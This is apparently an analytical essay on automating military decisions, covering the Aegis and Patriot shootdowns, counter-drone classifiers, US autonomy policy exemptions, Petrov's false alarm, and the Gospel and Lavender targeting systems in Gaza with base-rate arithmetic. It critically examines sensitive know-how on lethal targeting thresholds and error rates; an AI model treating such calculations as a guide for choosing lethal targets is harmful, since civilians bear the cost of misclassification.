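According to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), Aegis worked correctly and identified the aircraft as a civilian one that was climbing, while the crew reported a military aircraft descending towards them. The Navy's official investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports the narrower claim that the ship's recorded data showed an aircraft climbing and transmitting a civil identification code. The crew had to decide from those readings whether it was an airliner or a fighter.

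Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the shootdown as an example of the harm done by algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice even when it is good. They say the crew rejected the system's correct output, but they take this account from the 2024 brief, so their paper isn't separate confirmation. If the crew instead misread an altitude or a code under stress, the case isn't an example of algorithm aversion, and clearer displays might help more than greater trust in machines would.

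The case also fits poorly with the premise that people are too slow. The captain had a little under four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, dozens of times longer than the *Nitze*'s crew had in Montgomery's story. The track was not distinctive either, because the airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used.

An automatic mode might have done better than the people, who were wrong even though their data were right, and advocates of automation could argue that the machine should have decided. But it would have needed a rule for aircraft that approach the ship without a friendly military signal, and accurate data don't guarantee a good rule. If the rule had treated all such aircraft as hostile, the system would have shot down the airliner sooner.

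### The Patriot shootdowns

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March a battery hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. (In a third incident, a US aircraft attacked a Patriot battery that its pilot took for an enemy one.)

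The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss shows how a readable rule can fail. Patriot's software classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The jet met the software's criteria because they covered many such missiles from around the world instead of the few that Iraq might have had. The Tornado's friendly-identification equipment also appears to have failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and fired in what they believed was self-defence. Engineers could inspect the rule at any time, and a narrower version would probably have prevented the loss.

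Real targets were rare, so even a few such errors made up a large share of Patriot's engagements. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot had engaged nine ballistic missiles during about 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties. If it also engaged two friendly aircraft, that is only about one for every 20,000 sorties, but it is two of 11 engagements, or 18 percent. The error rate per exposed aircraft was also higher than the rate per sortie, since many sorties never came near a Patriot battery.

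Kahn and colleagues use Patriot and Aegis to compare how two organisations handle similar automation. Crews of either system can identify tracks by hand, let the software assign identities, or let it pick out threats for people to engage. They can also let it fire by itself, with a person able to stop it, at anything that meets set parameters such as location, speed and the response to an electronic friend-or-foe query. Both systems ran on written rules throughout.

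Army guidance in 2002 made automatic engagement the default for fighting, partly because a ballistic missile leaves so little time to respond. Critics said the Army's training stressed rote drills over judgement. Kahn and colleagues write that Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War added to the crews' confidence, and that crews learned to react quickly and trust the system. In some of the 2003 incidents, the system was in a semi-automatic mode that required human confirmation to attack, and a person confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified track.

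The Navy tended to rely on people. Several qualified sailors work on identifying a track, and they can do so by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. But a 1991 Navy training manual includes a rule for when time is short and an aircraft doesn't give the correct friendly response: "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A person carries out this rule, but its threshold for firing is very low, so giving the decision to people doesn't by itself make a defender cautious.

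Kahn and colleagues conclude that either approach can lead to disaster. The cases support that conclusion, but they can't show which approach is safer. The incidents happened 15 years apart, in different wars and against different mixtures of aircraft, and the comparison doesn't include how many decisions each service got right.

### What learning adds against drones

Drones are harder to identify with written rules than missiles are. A small drone flies low and slowly, reflects little radar energy, and can look much like a bird or background clutter. Listing every difference between a drone and a bird is hard, but a model can learn some of them from recorded radar, sound and video.

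Janssens and Middeldorp (2026), in *Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing*, divide counter-drone defence into seven steps: prevention, detection, tracking, classification and identification, judging intent, engagement, and analysis afterwards. They see a use for machine learning in detection, tracking, and classification and identification. They don't name judging intent as a use. Over a city, it may be the hardest step, because a hobbyist and an attacker can fly the same model of drone.

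Automating these steps can help defenders handle many targets at once as well as respond quickly. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Russia's air campaign against Ukrainian cities in October 2025 used 222 missiles and about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones, or about 170 drones a day. A propeller-driven Shahed flies at roughly 180 kilometres per hour, so defenders who detect one 50 kilometres away have more than 15 minutes before it arrives. That is enough time to think about one drone but not a hundred at once, especially when Russia mixes in cheap decoys. Software could relieve much of that pressure by sorting the tracks while people still decide whether to fire. A small drone diving at a trench from a few hundred metres away leaves defenders much less time to decide, as a missile does.

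A model that learns from data can fail in a new way, when it meets something its training data didn't include. In one of Janssens and Middeldorp's hypothetical cases, a security officer at a public event in a city relies on a radar model that has done well in both urban and rural tests. Its maker trained and tested it only on fixed-wing drones, which look like small aeroplanes, so it misses the attackers' drone, which has rotors. This mismatch between training data and actual use is called distribution shift, and attackers can cause it by buying a different type of drone. Engineers can read a written rule to see what it covers, even if it is out of date, as Patriot's missile criteria were. To find out what a learned model covers, they have to examine its training data or test it.

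In their invented military case, an army buys a radar model because it meets a target of 85 percent accuracy. The maker trained it in clear, dry weather and manipulated the results. A hailstorm then triggers a false reading, the commander fires too early, and the base is lost before the defenders can reload. Even if the 85 percent figure were accurate, it could be a poor basis for firing. If a radar tracks 10 drones and 990 birds in one night, and the model classifies 85 percent of each correctly, it flags eight or nine drones and about 149 birds. Only about 5 percent of its alerts are real, below even the 0.09 threshold for rockets over an empty zone.

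Defenders can often reduce the harm from a false alarm by choosing a different weapon. Jamming a harmless drone's radio link may only make its owner lose the drone, while firing a missile near an airport could kill people. A model too inaccurate to trigger the missile might be accurate enough to trigger the jammer, provided the jamming doesn't disrupt something important nearby.

The Pentagon has recently applied the argument from speed to its own approval processes. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports on a memo of 28 September that covers military bases, critical infrastructure and other sites in the United States. The memo requires officials who review counter-drone requests to treat delay as an operational risk, and it seeks to cut the time for security approvals of tested systems from months to days or weeks. The defense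 secretary issued a corrected copy in November, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

Slow approvals can leave a base undefended, but an official reviewing a system's safety has more time than a gunner with five seconds to decide. In an extra week, the official may find that the training data contained no drones with rotors. Sites inside the United States also tend to have civil aircraft nearby, so false alarms are dangerous with any system that fires interceptors.

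### The exemption for local defence

US policy gives close defence special treatment. The rule is in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). Most autonomous weapon systems need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces put them into use. The directive exempts some defensive systems from this senior review, though not from testing, legal review or the requirement for appropriate human judgement. The wording sets several limits:

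- **"Operator-supervised"** means that operators can intervene and stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. They don't have to approve each shot.
- **"Materiel targets"** are equipment. The system may select a missile or a drone, but not a person.
- **"Local defense"** covers fixed installations, and vehicles, ships or aircraft with people on board. The weapon itself may be elsewhere if a network connects it to what it protects.
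- **"Time-critical or saturation attacks"** are those that leave too little time for a decision, or that involve too many weapons for people to handle.

These limits largely match the four premises. People need help because of deadlines and mass attacks, equipment is easier to recognise than a fighter among civilians, local defence restricts the area, and a miss is more serious because there are people inside the base or ship.

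The match is imperfect. An aircraft is equipment whether or not it has people in it, so "materiel" would not clearly have excluded the Airbus or the Tornado. Supervision is also limited, because a person who is too slow to approve a shot in five seconds is too slow to veto it. In the fastest engagements, the supervisor can stop the second wrong shot but probably not the first. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, writes that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The directive's wording is also easy to misread, since "operator-supervised" can sound as if someone approves each attack.

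The 2023 version also exempts supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels against equipment. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that this made it easier to develop an armed robot dog. The reasoning behind the main exemption is much weaker here because, if nobody is on board, a miss may destroy only a machine, and a small L_miss raises the threshold. If losing the robot counts as a loss of 1 and a false alarm as a loss of 10, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91, the reverse of the rocket example.

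The exemption also applies whether a system uses written rules or a learned model. If a company replaced the identification rules in an exempt air defence system with a neural network, the U.S. Department of Defense would require new tests but not senior review, as long as the system's intended use remained local defence. The exemption probably seemed safe because of the long record of guns and interceptors, but that record comes mostly from systems whose rules people wrote.

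The text may soon change. CSIS reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. In August, the Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the January 2023 version.

### Nuclear early warning

Nuclear early warning is also defensive and urgent, but it is one of the worst candidates for automation. On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet warning centre near Moscow when the satellite system reported an American missile launch, followed by four more. The computer rated the warning as highly reliable. A missile from the United States would have taken about half an hour to arrive, leaving Soviet leaders less time than that to respond. Petrov reported the warning as a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had picked up sunlight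 reflecting off high clouds.

The system ran on written rules, and a learned model would have faced the same lack of evidence. It could have trained on test launches and simulated attacks, but no real nuclear missile attack had ever happened. Engineers also had little experience of what the new satellites would detect at every angle of the sun. The task gave almost no feedback on missed detections, the opponent had strong reason to deceive the sensors, and nobody could have reversed a launch. This task therefore fails nearly all the suitability conditions, although its deadline is similar to those in air defence.

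Retaliation also has a much higher threshold than interception. An interceptor that hits its target removes the threat, but a retaliatory strike can't stop warheads already in flight. It might destroy some weapons that the attacker hasn't yet fired, so q is small but perhaps not zero. If the two losses were equal and retaliation prevented 1 percent of the damage, the threshold would be 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Petrov later described the decision as close to an even guess. A 50 percent chance would have been ample reason to fire an interceptor at a rocket over an empty field, but it was far below the threshold for retaliation.

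Petrov relied partly on facts that weren't in the satellite data. A real American attack would probably have begun with far more than five missiles, the warning system was new, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. This reasoning was sensible but could have failed, since an attacker who knew about it could have opened with five. Petrov also didn't control any missiles. Other officers would have had to pass on a mistaken warning and political leaders to act on it, so nobody can know whether such a warning would have led to war.

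Supporters of launching on warning argue that a country must be ready to fire before incoming warheads destroy its missiles, because an enemy who expects that response won't attack. This is a reason to adopt the policy before a crisis, but it does little to make an ambiguous alarm more credible. A government with missile submarines at sea can usually wait, since they would probably survive a first strike and could still retaliate. It partly creates its own deadline by keeping land-based missiles ready to launch on warning.

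## Choosing targets for attack

People planning an attack can usually wait longer than a crew facing an incoming missile, and they can often choose not to attack a target. The main argument for giving them machine learning is that analysts have far more information than they can read. But choosing a target involves three separate jobs, and software may be good at one and poor at another.

### Detecting, rating and recommending

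**Detecting an object** means finding a launcher, a vehicle or a tunnel entrance in sensor data. The evidence is physical, and a second analyst can look at the same image. A Washington Post investigation, reprinted in the NZ Herald, reported that Israel used software to search thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to conceal digging for buried rockets. A former officer said the tools cut a week of work to 30 minutes.

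**Rating a person** means estimating how likely it is that someone belongs to an armed group. A fighter asleep at home looks like any other man, so the model has to use indirect signs such as phone contacts. Analysts can confirm membership for only a few of the people it rates.

**Recommending a strike** means proposing that a commander attack a particular target at a particular time with a particular weapon. Even when the target is lawful, someone has to weigh what the attack would achieve against the civilians it might kill.

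A system can detect an object correctly and still contribute to a disaster when a commander decides whether to attack it. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) describes a 2019 raid by US special forces on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers driving home. The US military rejected his claim.

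If Barakat's account is right, the detection was correct, since there was a vehicle. The mistake was treating it as a threat, and a more accurate detector would also have found the vehicle.

### Why rare targets produce many false alarms

Rating people has the same problem as the radar that flagged more birds than drones. The base rate, the share of real targets among all cases examined, is very low. Suppose a model rates one million people, of whom 2 percent are fighters, and finds 90 percent of those fighters. The share of fighters on its list then depends on how often it wrongly flags non-fighters.

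| | Wrongly flags 1% of others | Wrongly flags 10% of others |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters flagged (of 20,000) | 18,000 | 18,000 |
| Others flagged (of 980,000) | 9,800 | 98,000 |
| Share of flagged people who are fighters | About 65% | About 16% |
| Share of all one million people classified correctly | 98.8% | 90% |

The 2 percent figure is realistic for Gaza. According to +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, Israeli military intelligence listed 47,653 people as active in the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, about 2 percent of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. The journalists could not verify the captured documents behind the list.

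A claim of "90 percent accuracy" could describe either column of the table. The model on the right finds 90 percent of fighters, clears 90 percent of other people and classifies 90 percent of the population correctly. Its developer could honestly call it 90 percent accurate, although more than five in six of the people it flags are not fighters. The model on the left also finds 90 percent of fighters, but fighters make up four times as large a share of the people it flags. A model that flagged nobody would classify 98 percent of the population correctly.

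The phrase could also mean that 90 percent of the flagged people are fighters, which is what a commander would most want to know. For that to be true while the model still finds 18,000 fighters, it could wrongly flag only 2,000 of the 980,000 people who are not fighters, or about 0.2 percent.

### Gospel and Lavender

The Israeli military has confirmed that it has two systems, Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) and Lavender, but it disputes most public accounts of how it used them in Gaza. Those accounts come largely from Israeli soldiers and officers who spoke to journalists anonymously.

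Gospel suggests buildings and other physical objects as targets. Israel's military, the IDF (2024), describes it as a tool that combines datasets and points analysts to objects that may have a military use. Human Rights Watch (2024), drawing on media reports, writes that Gospel's lists include tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants and "power targets". Current and former intelligence analysts describe power targets as civilian structures that the military attacks to shock the population into putting pressure on Hamas. A family home is listed because of who supposedly lives there, so Gospel does more than detect objects, and a mistake about a person can put the wrong building on the list.

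In +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), six Israeli intelligence officers said that the Lavender system gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant. It learns the characteristics of known militants and looks for those characteristics in the rest of the population. At its peak, the officers said, it marked 37,000 people as potential targets. Fortune (2024) said it could not verify their accounts. The Washington Post later interviewed more than a dozen people and heard a similar description of the scores. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant could raise a person's score, as could frequently changing phones or addresses.

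The military denies this. In its statement in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it said it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom forces could attack. CNA's *Israel army rejects testimonies in film about AI-powered killing in Gaza* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the military also rejected the testimony of 24 military and intelligence insiders in the film *NAZA*.

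The denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 talk in which the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a machine learning tool for "finding new terrorists" that the unit had used in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was Lavender or something built on the same technology, though it could not examine the system.

The talk also described the training method, positive unlabelled learning. Engineers train the model on a set of known militants and a much larger set of people whose status is unknown. The method suits intelligence work because it needs no list of confirmed civilians, but without such a list it is hard to measure how often the model wrongly flags a civilian.

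### What the 90 percent measured

Ynetnews reports that Lavender "achieved a 90% accuracy rate", which could mean any of the things above. Sources told +972 Magazine that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people the system had selected and found it right about their affiliation with Hamas in 90 percent of cases. If so, the figure applies to the people Lavender flagged, and about one in ten of them was wrongly identified.

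The reported length of the list also makes the worst case in the table unlikely. A model that wrongly flagged 10 percent of Gaza's other residents would have marked more than 220,000 of them, but the sources described a list of 37,000 people in total. If one in ten people on that list were there by mistake, that would still be 3,700 people.

The true error rate could be higher than the check found, because the list changed afterwards. A senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", and a sample drawn at one threshold does not measure the error rate at a lower one. At times, a broader definition of a Hamas operative also added police officers and civil defence workers to the list.

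Affiliation with Hamas is also a looser test than membership in its armed wing. Another source said the training data included civil defence workers. If the people checking the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have counted some civilians as correctly identified. A correct name can still lead to the wrong person, because people in Gaza often passed their phones to relatives. If 90 percent of the names were right and phone tracking led to the right person 90 percent of the time, only 81 percent of attacks would be aimed at a militant.

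The law of armed conflict sets no permitted error rate for verifying targets, and Human Rights Watch stresses that the law presumes people to be civilians. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), by Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, discusses an analysis that concludes Lavender violates this law. The military answers that nobody may rely on Lavender alone. Much of the legal question therefore depends on what analysts did after the software produced a name.

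### How long approvals took

B. told +972 Magazine of spending about 20 seconds on each junior target, checking only that the person was a man. The armed groups have no women in their ranks, so a woman's name suggested an error. A separate assessment of expected civilian harm followed. The Washington Post's sources said that vetting recommendations from Gospel and Lavender took from three minutes to five hours. They also said that the military had required two pieces of human intelligence to support a Lavender prediction, but cut this to one at the start of the war. One soldier said that some poorly trained troops attacked people without any corroboration.

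According to the IDF, an analyst must independently examine every suggestion, an authorised officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides on the strike. The IDF's account does not give times for these steps. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Elliott, 2024) proposes that the military is describing how the process should work, while the anonymous sources are describing what people did under pressure. This seems plausible. The figures of 20 seconds and five hours could also both be true, for different units, targets and weeks.

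Elliott also argues from the pace of the bombing. The air force announced 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and Elliott estimates that perhaps ten military lawyers were available at a time. If they had reviewed every target, each would have had about 17 minutes per case. Cox, a former military lawyer, replied that a lawyer does not have to review every target, and that Elliott trusted unnamed sources too readily. According to +972 Magazine, the army approved the wholesale use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, so the pace of the first four days is poor evidence of how carefully anyone checked the lists.

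The kind of check matters at least as much as its length. The weaker model in the table lists 18,000 fighters and 98,000 other people. If half of those others are women, removing every woman raises the share of fighters from 16 percent to only 27 percent. If human sources must instead confirm each name, and each source confirms 90 percent of fighters and 10 percent of other people, requiring one source raises the share to 62 percent and requiring two raises it to 94 percent. The second source adds this much only if it is independent of the first, since two informants who repeat the same rumour provide little more evidence than one.

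Defenders can't change how soon an incoming missile will arrive, but nothing about a junior militant at home forces an officer to decide in 20 seconds. Checking where the person is may be urgent, but analysts can check days earlier whether the person belongs to the militant group. The Washington Post describes a target centre with about 300 soldiers. If all of them had worked only on this, they could have spent an hour on each of 37,000 names in about 15 eight-hour shifts. Most presumably had other work, so the estimate is generous, but it suggests that the hurry came largely from how many targets commanders wanted.

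### US strikes in Somalia

Strikes with and without AI can't be cleanly compared in Gaza, but Shabibi tried to compare them in Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures that Airwars and The Intercept published in November 2026. Airwars recorded 64 alleged US strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before Maven, and 153 alleged strikes and at least 79 civilian deaths in the two years after. The share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians rose from about one in seven to more than one in five.

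The increase in strikes accounts for more than half of the increase in deaths. Before Maven there were 0.39 recorded deaths per strike. At that rate, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 people, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect a rise to 0.52 deaths per strike. This rise is less certain and could easily be due to chance, because the proportions imply only about nine harmful strikes in the earlier period and a little over 30 in the later one.

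Other changes could explain both parts. The War Horse reports that in late March 2017 President Trump declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which gave commanders more freedom to strike. Until then they had to confirm a target's identity and ensure that an attack would not hurt civilian bystanders. Strikes surged from April, eight months before Maven arrived, so the stricter rules covered part of the "before" period but none of the "after" period. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors.

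The counts are uncertain. They total at least 104 deaths across the two periods, but Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives a minimum of 91 for the entire campaign, counting only well-supported or officially confirmed cases. The higher total must therefore include some weaker reports, or cases Airwars has assessed differently at different times. The US military acknowledges only five civilian deaths in Somalia.

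A better study would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that did not, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it and may not have the records to do so. When Airwars (2026) asked about a 2024 strike in Iraq that killed a 20-year-old student, a spokesperson replied that the military has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in specific airstrikes.

The Somalia figures don't show that Maven caused the extra deaths, but they do count against confident claims that it protected civilians. If it had helped enough to outweigh the other changes, deaths would have fallen. A smaller benefit could still be hidden in the data. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to protecting civilians. The early models were much weaker than today's and detected objects with less than 30 percent accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, according to a book by the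 journalist Katrina Manson.

### The humanitarian case

Software can process more evidence than a person can. An analyst with an hour might read one informant's report and watch some drone video, while a program can compare years of imagery, intercepted calls and property records. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, criticises Israel's practice but accepts that machine learning could in theory make analysts much more accurate. The IDF says its tools reduce errors this way. It told the Washington Post that they had "minimised collateral damage", but it has published no figures that would let outsiders check.

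The strongest humanitarian use of machine learning in targeting may be looking for civilians. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), a review of thousands of incidents in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen, describes harm that occurred because nobody had noticed civilians in the area of fire. Software that detected people in video of the area could warn the planners.

False alarms matter much less when a model is used to warn that civilians may be present at a planned strike. Suppose a force plans 10,000 strikes, and unnoticed civilians are present at 2 percent of them. A model with the error rates of the weaker one in the table would give correct warnings for 180 strikes and false ones for 980. Only 16 percent of its warnings would be right, as before. But planners would have to re-examine only six or seven strikes for each one where they found civilians, and most false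 warnings would only cause a delay. Error rates that are unacceptable for nominating people as targets can therefore be acceptable for this task. The model would still miss civilians at 20 strikes, so commanders could not treat the absence of a warning as proof that an area was empty.

Such tools also need good data. Israel estimated how far people had evacuated parts of Gaza by tracking their mobile phones across a map of 620 blocks. Human Rights Watch points out that power cuts and damaged networks make those locations unreliable. If 100 phones normally connect in a block and a blackout leaves 20 working, the block can look 80 percent empty even if everyone has stayed, which makes an attack look safer than it is.

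Better information about a target can help planners choose a smaller bomb or aim at one floor of a building, but they don't always use it that way. +972 Magazine's sources said the IDF preferred unguided bombs for junior militants, to save more expensive guided bombs, and that it accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each such target. The IDF replied that most of its munitions are precision-guided and that it assesses civilian harm separately for every strike. If the sources are right, even a perfect count of the people in a house would often not have stopped the attack.

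B. defended Lavender on different grounds, saying that a statistical mechanism was more trustworthy than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This argument deserves serious consideration, because grief and anger do lead people to kill civilians, and software applies the same threshold to everyone. But people choose that threshold and decide how many bystanders' deaths to accept. A furious army can be permissive in both choices, and the software will then apply them consistently to thousands of people.

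### The argument from scale

Most criticism of AI targeting concerns errors. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, makes an argument that would hold even if the software made none. Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, developed it with Yuval Shany of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The law of armed conflict permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them.
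2. Armies have left many lawful targets alone, partly for moral or practical reasons and partly because they could not find them all.
3. Decision support systems find targets much faster, which removes the limit on capacity.
4. Armies can then attack far more often without breaking any rule, and total destruction grows.

The third step has some support from Israel's leaders. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets in Gaza a year and that the machine produced 100 a day, 730 times as many. Kohavi was boasting about a programme he had championed, and his figures count all nominated targets, whether or not they were correct. By mid-December 2023 Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), and the military said that AI had helped select many of them.

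Growth on this scale can increase the number of mistaken strikes even when accuracy improves greatly. If an army makes 100 strikes and 10 percent hit the wrong target, it makes 10 mistakes. If better software halves the error rate but lets the army make 5,000 strikes, it makes 250 mistakes. Civilians also die in lawful attacks on correct targets. The rule of proportionality does little to limit total civilian deaths, because commanders weigh civilian harm against military advantage one attack at a time. In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) turns this point into an accusation that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions.

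A commander who can make only ten attacks would do better to choose from 1,000 candidate targets than from 20, because the longer list probably includes more targets far from civilians. Supporters also argue that finding targets faster shortens wars. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America told the Washington Post that a shorter war would mean fewer casualties. Whether finding more targets helps or harms civilians depends on whether commanders use the longer list to choose more carefully or to strike more often. The pace of US strikes on Iran in 2026 suggests that the US, like Israel, is willing to use it to strike more often.

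Israel seems to have decided to increase the rate of its strikes in Gaza before turning to automation. +972 Magazine's sources said that the army first made every member of Hamas's armed wing a target, regardless of rank, and then turned to software because people could not process tens of thousands of names. The Washington Post's account fits this. Israel began the war with targets collected over years, and when these ran low, Gospel supplied hundreds more and the bombing continued without a pause.

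Nobody knows what would have happened without the software. The army might have slowed down, or it might have bombed whole districts on worse information. Shereshevsky calls this a major open question and the argument from scale theoretical. Shereshevsky also doubts the more common fear that officers will simply approve whatever a machine suggests, having found no sign of it in an experiment run with two colleagues. The concern about scale doesn't depend on that fear, since officers could examine each of 5,000 targets carefully and still approve them all.

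Shereshevsky and Shany suggest stricter proportionality rules for strikes that rely on decision support. One version would presume a strike unlawful if expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed number, and another would allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Either would restore some of the restraint that limited capacity used to provide. But with a fixed number, the defending side would know how many civilians to keep around a weapon to protect it from attack.

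## Whether the line between defence and attack holds

The contrast between close defence and the choice of targets suggests a simple rule that machines may fire on their own in defence but people must decide on attacks. To apply it, an armed force has to know which acts are defensive, and people use "defensive" in at least three ways.

### Three meanings of "defensive"

A war can be defensive, as when a state fights to repel an invader. A unit's posture can be defensive, as when a battalion holds a line of trenches. A single act can also be defensive if it stops an attack already under way. Such acts can be called "interception", and the standard example is shooting down a missile in flight.

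The 1973 war between Egypt and Israel shows how far these meanings can diverge. Egypt's army crossed the Suez Canal under the cover of anti-aircraft missiles. Egypt saw the war as recovering land that Israel had captured in 1967, and Israel saw it as aggression, so the two governments disagreed about who was defending. The army's posture was offensive, but its missile batteries were intercepting attacks when they shot down aircraft on their way to bomb the crossing.

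The argument for automation depends on the task being interception. Its premises about time, targets, area and the consequences of holding fire don't depend on whether the war is just, since a missile takes as long to reach an aggressor's ship as a victim's. Being in a defensive position makes little difference either, because troops in a trench may have hours to decide whether to shell a farmhouse. In RUSI's *Human-Machine Teaming’s Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made*, Peter Layton credits decision support software with partly offsetting Russia's advantage in numbers. Ukraine is fighting a defensive war, but its software also helps to find targets, and a just cause is no reason to let software do this without a person involved.

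The law of armed conflict applies its rules on attacks to defence as well. Additional Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or defence", and Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* (2025) applies this definition to cyber operations. Firing an interceptor over a town can therefore count as an attack, and whoever plans it has to consider where the debris will fall.

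### Jervis on telling weapons apart

Governments tried to sort weapons into defensive and offensive types long before computers could fire them. The political scientist Robert Jervis reviewed these attempts in 1978 as part of a theory of the security dilemma, the problem that a state's efforts to protect itself often make its neighbours less safe. If the two types were easy to tell apart, a peaceful state could avoid alarming others by buying only defensive weapons.

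Jervis found that defence and attack are often hard to tell apart. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman at the disarmament talks between the world wars, said that a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". German tanks broke through the French lines in 1940, but a concentrated French tank reserve could have cut them off. Jervis judged that Egypt could not have attacked in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, which look purely defensive because they can be used only when the enemy comes to them.

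He still thought some distinctions were possible. A fortress can't invade anyone, so a state that relies on fortresses is not much of a threat. Lundgren and Wood (2026) use a similar marker in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*. They accept that a clean division is difficult but treat "defensive" and "offensive" as a useful rule of thumb, since a weapon fixed to one point or platform will often have a defensive role. This marker is awkward for automation because it suggests that an anti-personnel landmine is defensive. The mine never moves, and an army may lay it only to protect its own positions, but it can't distinguish a soldier from a child.

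Jervis asked whether a state's weapons threaten its neighbours, not whether a machine should fire a particular shot. He counted defences that protect cities from nuclear attack as offensive, because a state that no longer fears retaliation can threaten others more freely. Automating such a defence could make sense to its crew and still alarm the other side. His work suggests that "defensive" usually describes how a weapon is used, and that exempting defensive *systems* from rules on automation will probably exempt uses that nobody intended.

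### Six hard cases

Suppose a warship off an enemy coast is supporting an invasion and an anti-ship missile comes at it. Shooting down the missile is still an interception, even though the ship's posture is offensive and the war may be unjust, and the argument from speed applies in full. But the Russian state arms exporter says that the AK-630M-2, a gun for close defence against missiles, can also fire at "open enemy manpower and firing points on the shore" (cited in *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts's 2021 study of 28 air defence systems). If a navy approved automatic fire for the gun instead of only for stopping missiles, the approval would also cover shooting people on a beach.

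Destroying a launcher that has not yet fired would protect the people it threatens, but no attack is under way. Suppose a model recognises launchers perfectly, and crews raise their missiles nine times in drills for every real launch. Only one raised launcher in ten is then about to fire. In peacetime, acting on that evidence could start a war. During a war, the launcher is normally a lawful target whether or not it is about to fire, so the doubt matters less. But the strike is then ordinary targeting, and a force that wants to automate it has to find the launcher, tell it from decoys and check who is nearby.

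In counter-battery fire, radar tracks an incoming shell, software traces its path back to the gun, and friendly artillery fires at that point. John Canning, a US Navy engineer, proposed that armed robots protect themselves in a similar way, reasoning in *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems* that once someone has opened fire, "hostile intent is already established". That is an advantage over the launcher case, but it doesn't show what else is near the gun. If the radar locates the gun to within 50 metres, it could be anywhere in an area of about 7,850 square metres, slightly larger than a football pitch, which in a town could include several homes. Return fire can't stop shells already in the air, and it prevents later ones only if the gun hasn't moved.

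A strike on a fleeing commander has a real deadline but does not intercept an attack. The time pressure makes the decision harder, but no more suitable for a machine. Suppose analysts are 70 percent sure that a man getting into a car is an enemy commander. A second source could settle who he is, but there is a 40 percent chance that the car disappears first. Striking now carries a 30 percent chance of killing the wrong man, while waiting carries a 28 percent chance (0.7 × 0.4) that the commander escapes. Software can help to estimate these probabilities, but the choice depends on how much worse one outcome is than the other and on whether the commander could be found again.

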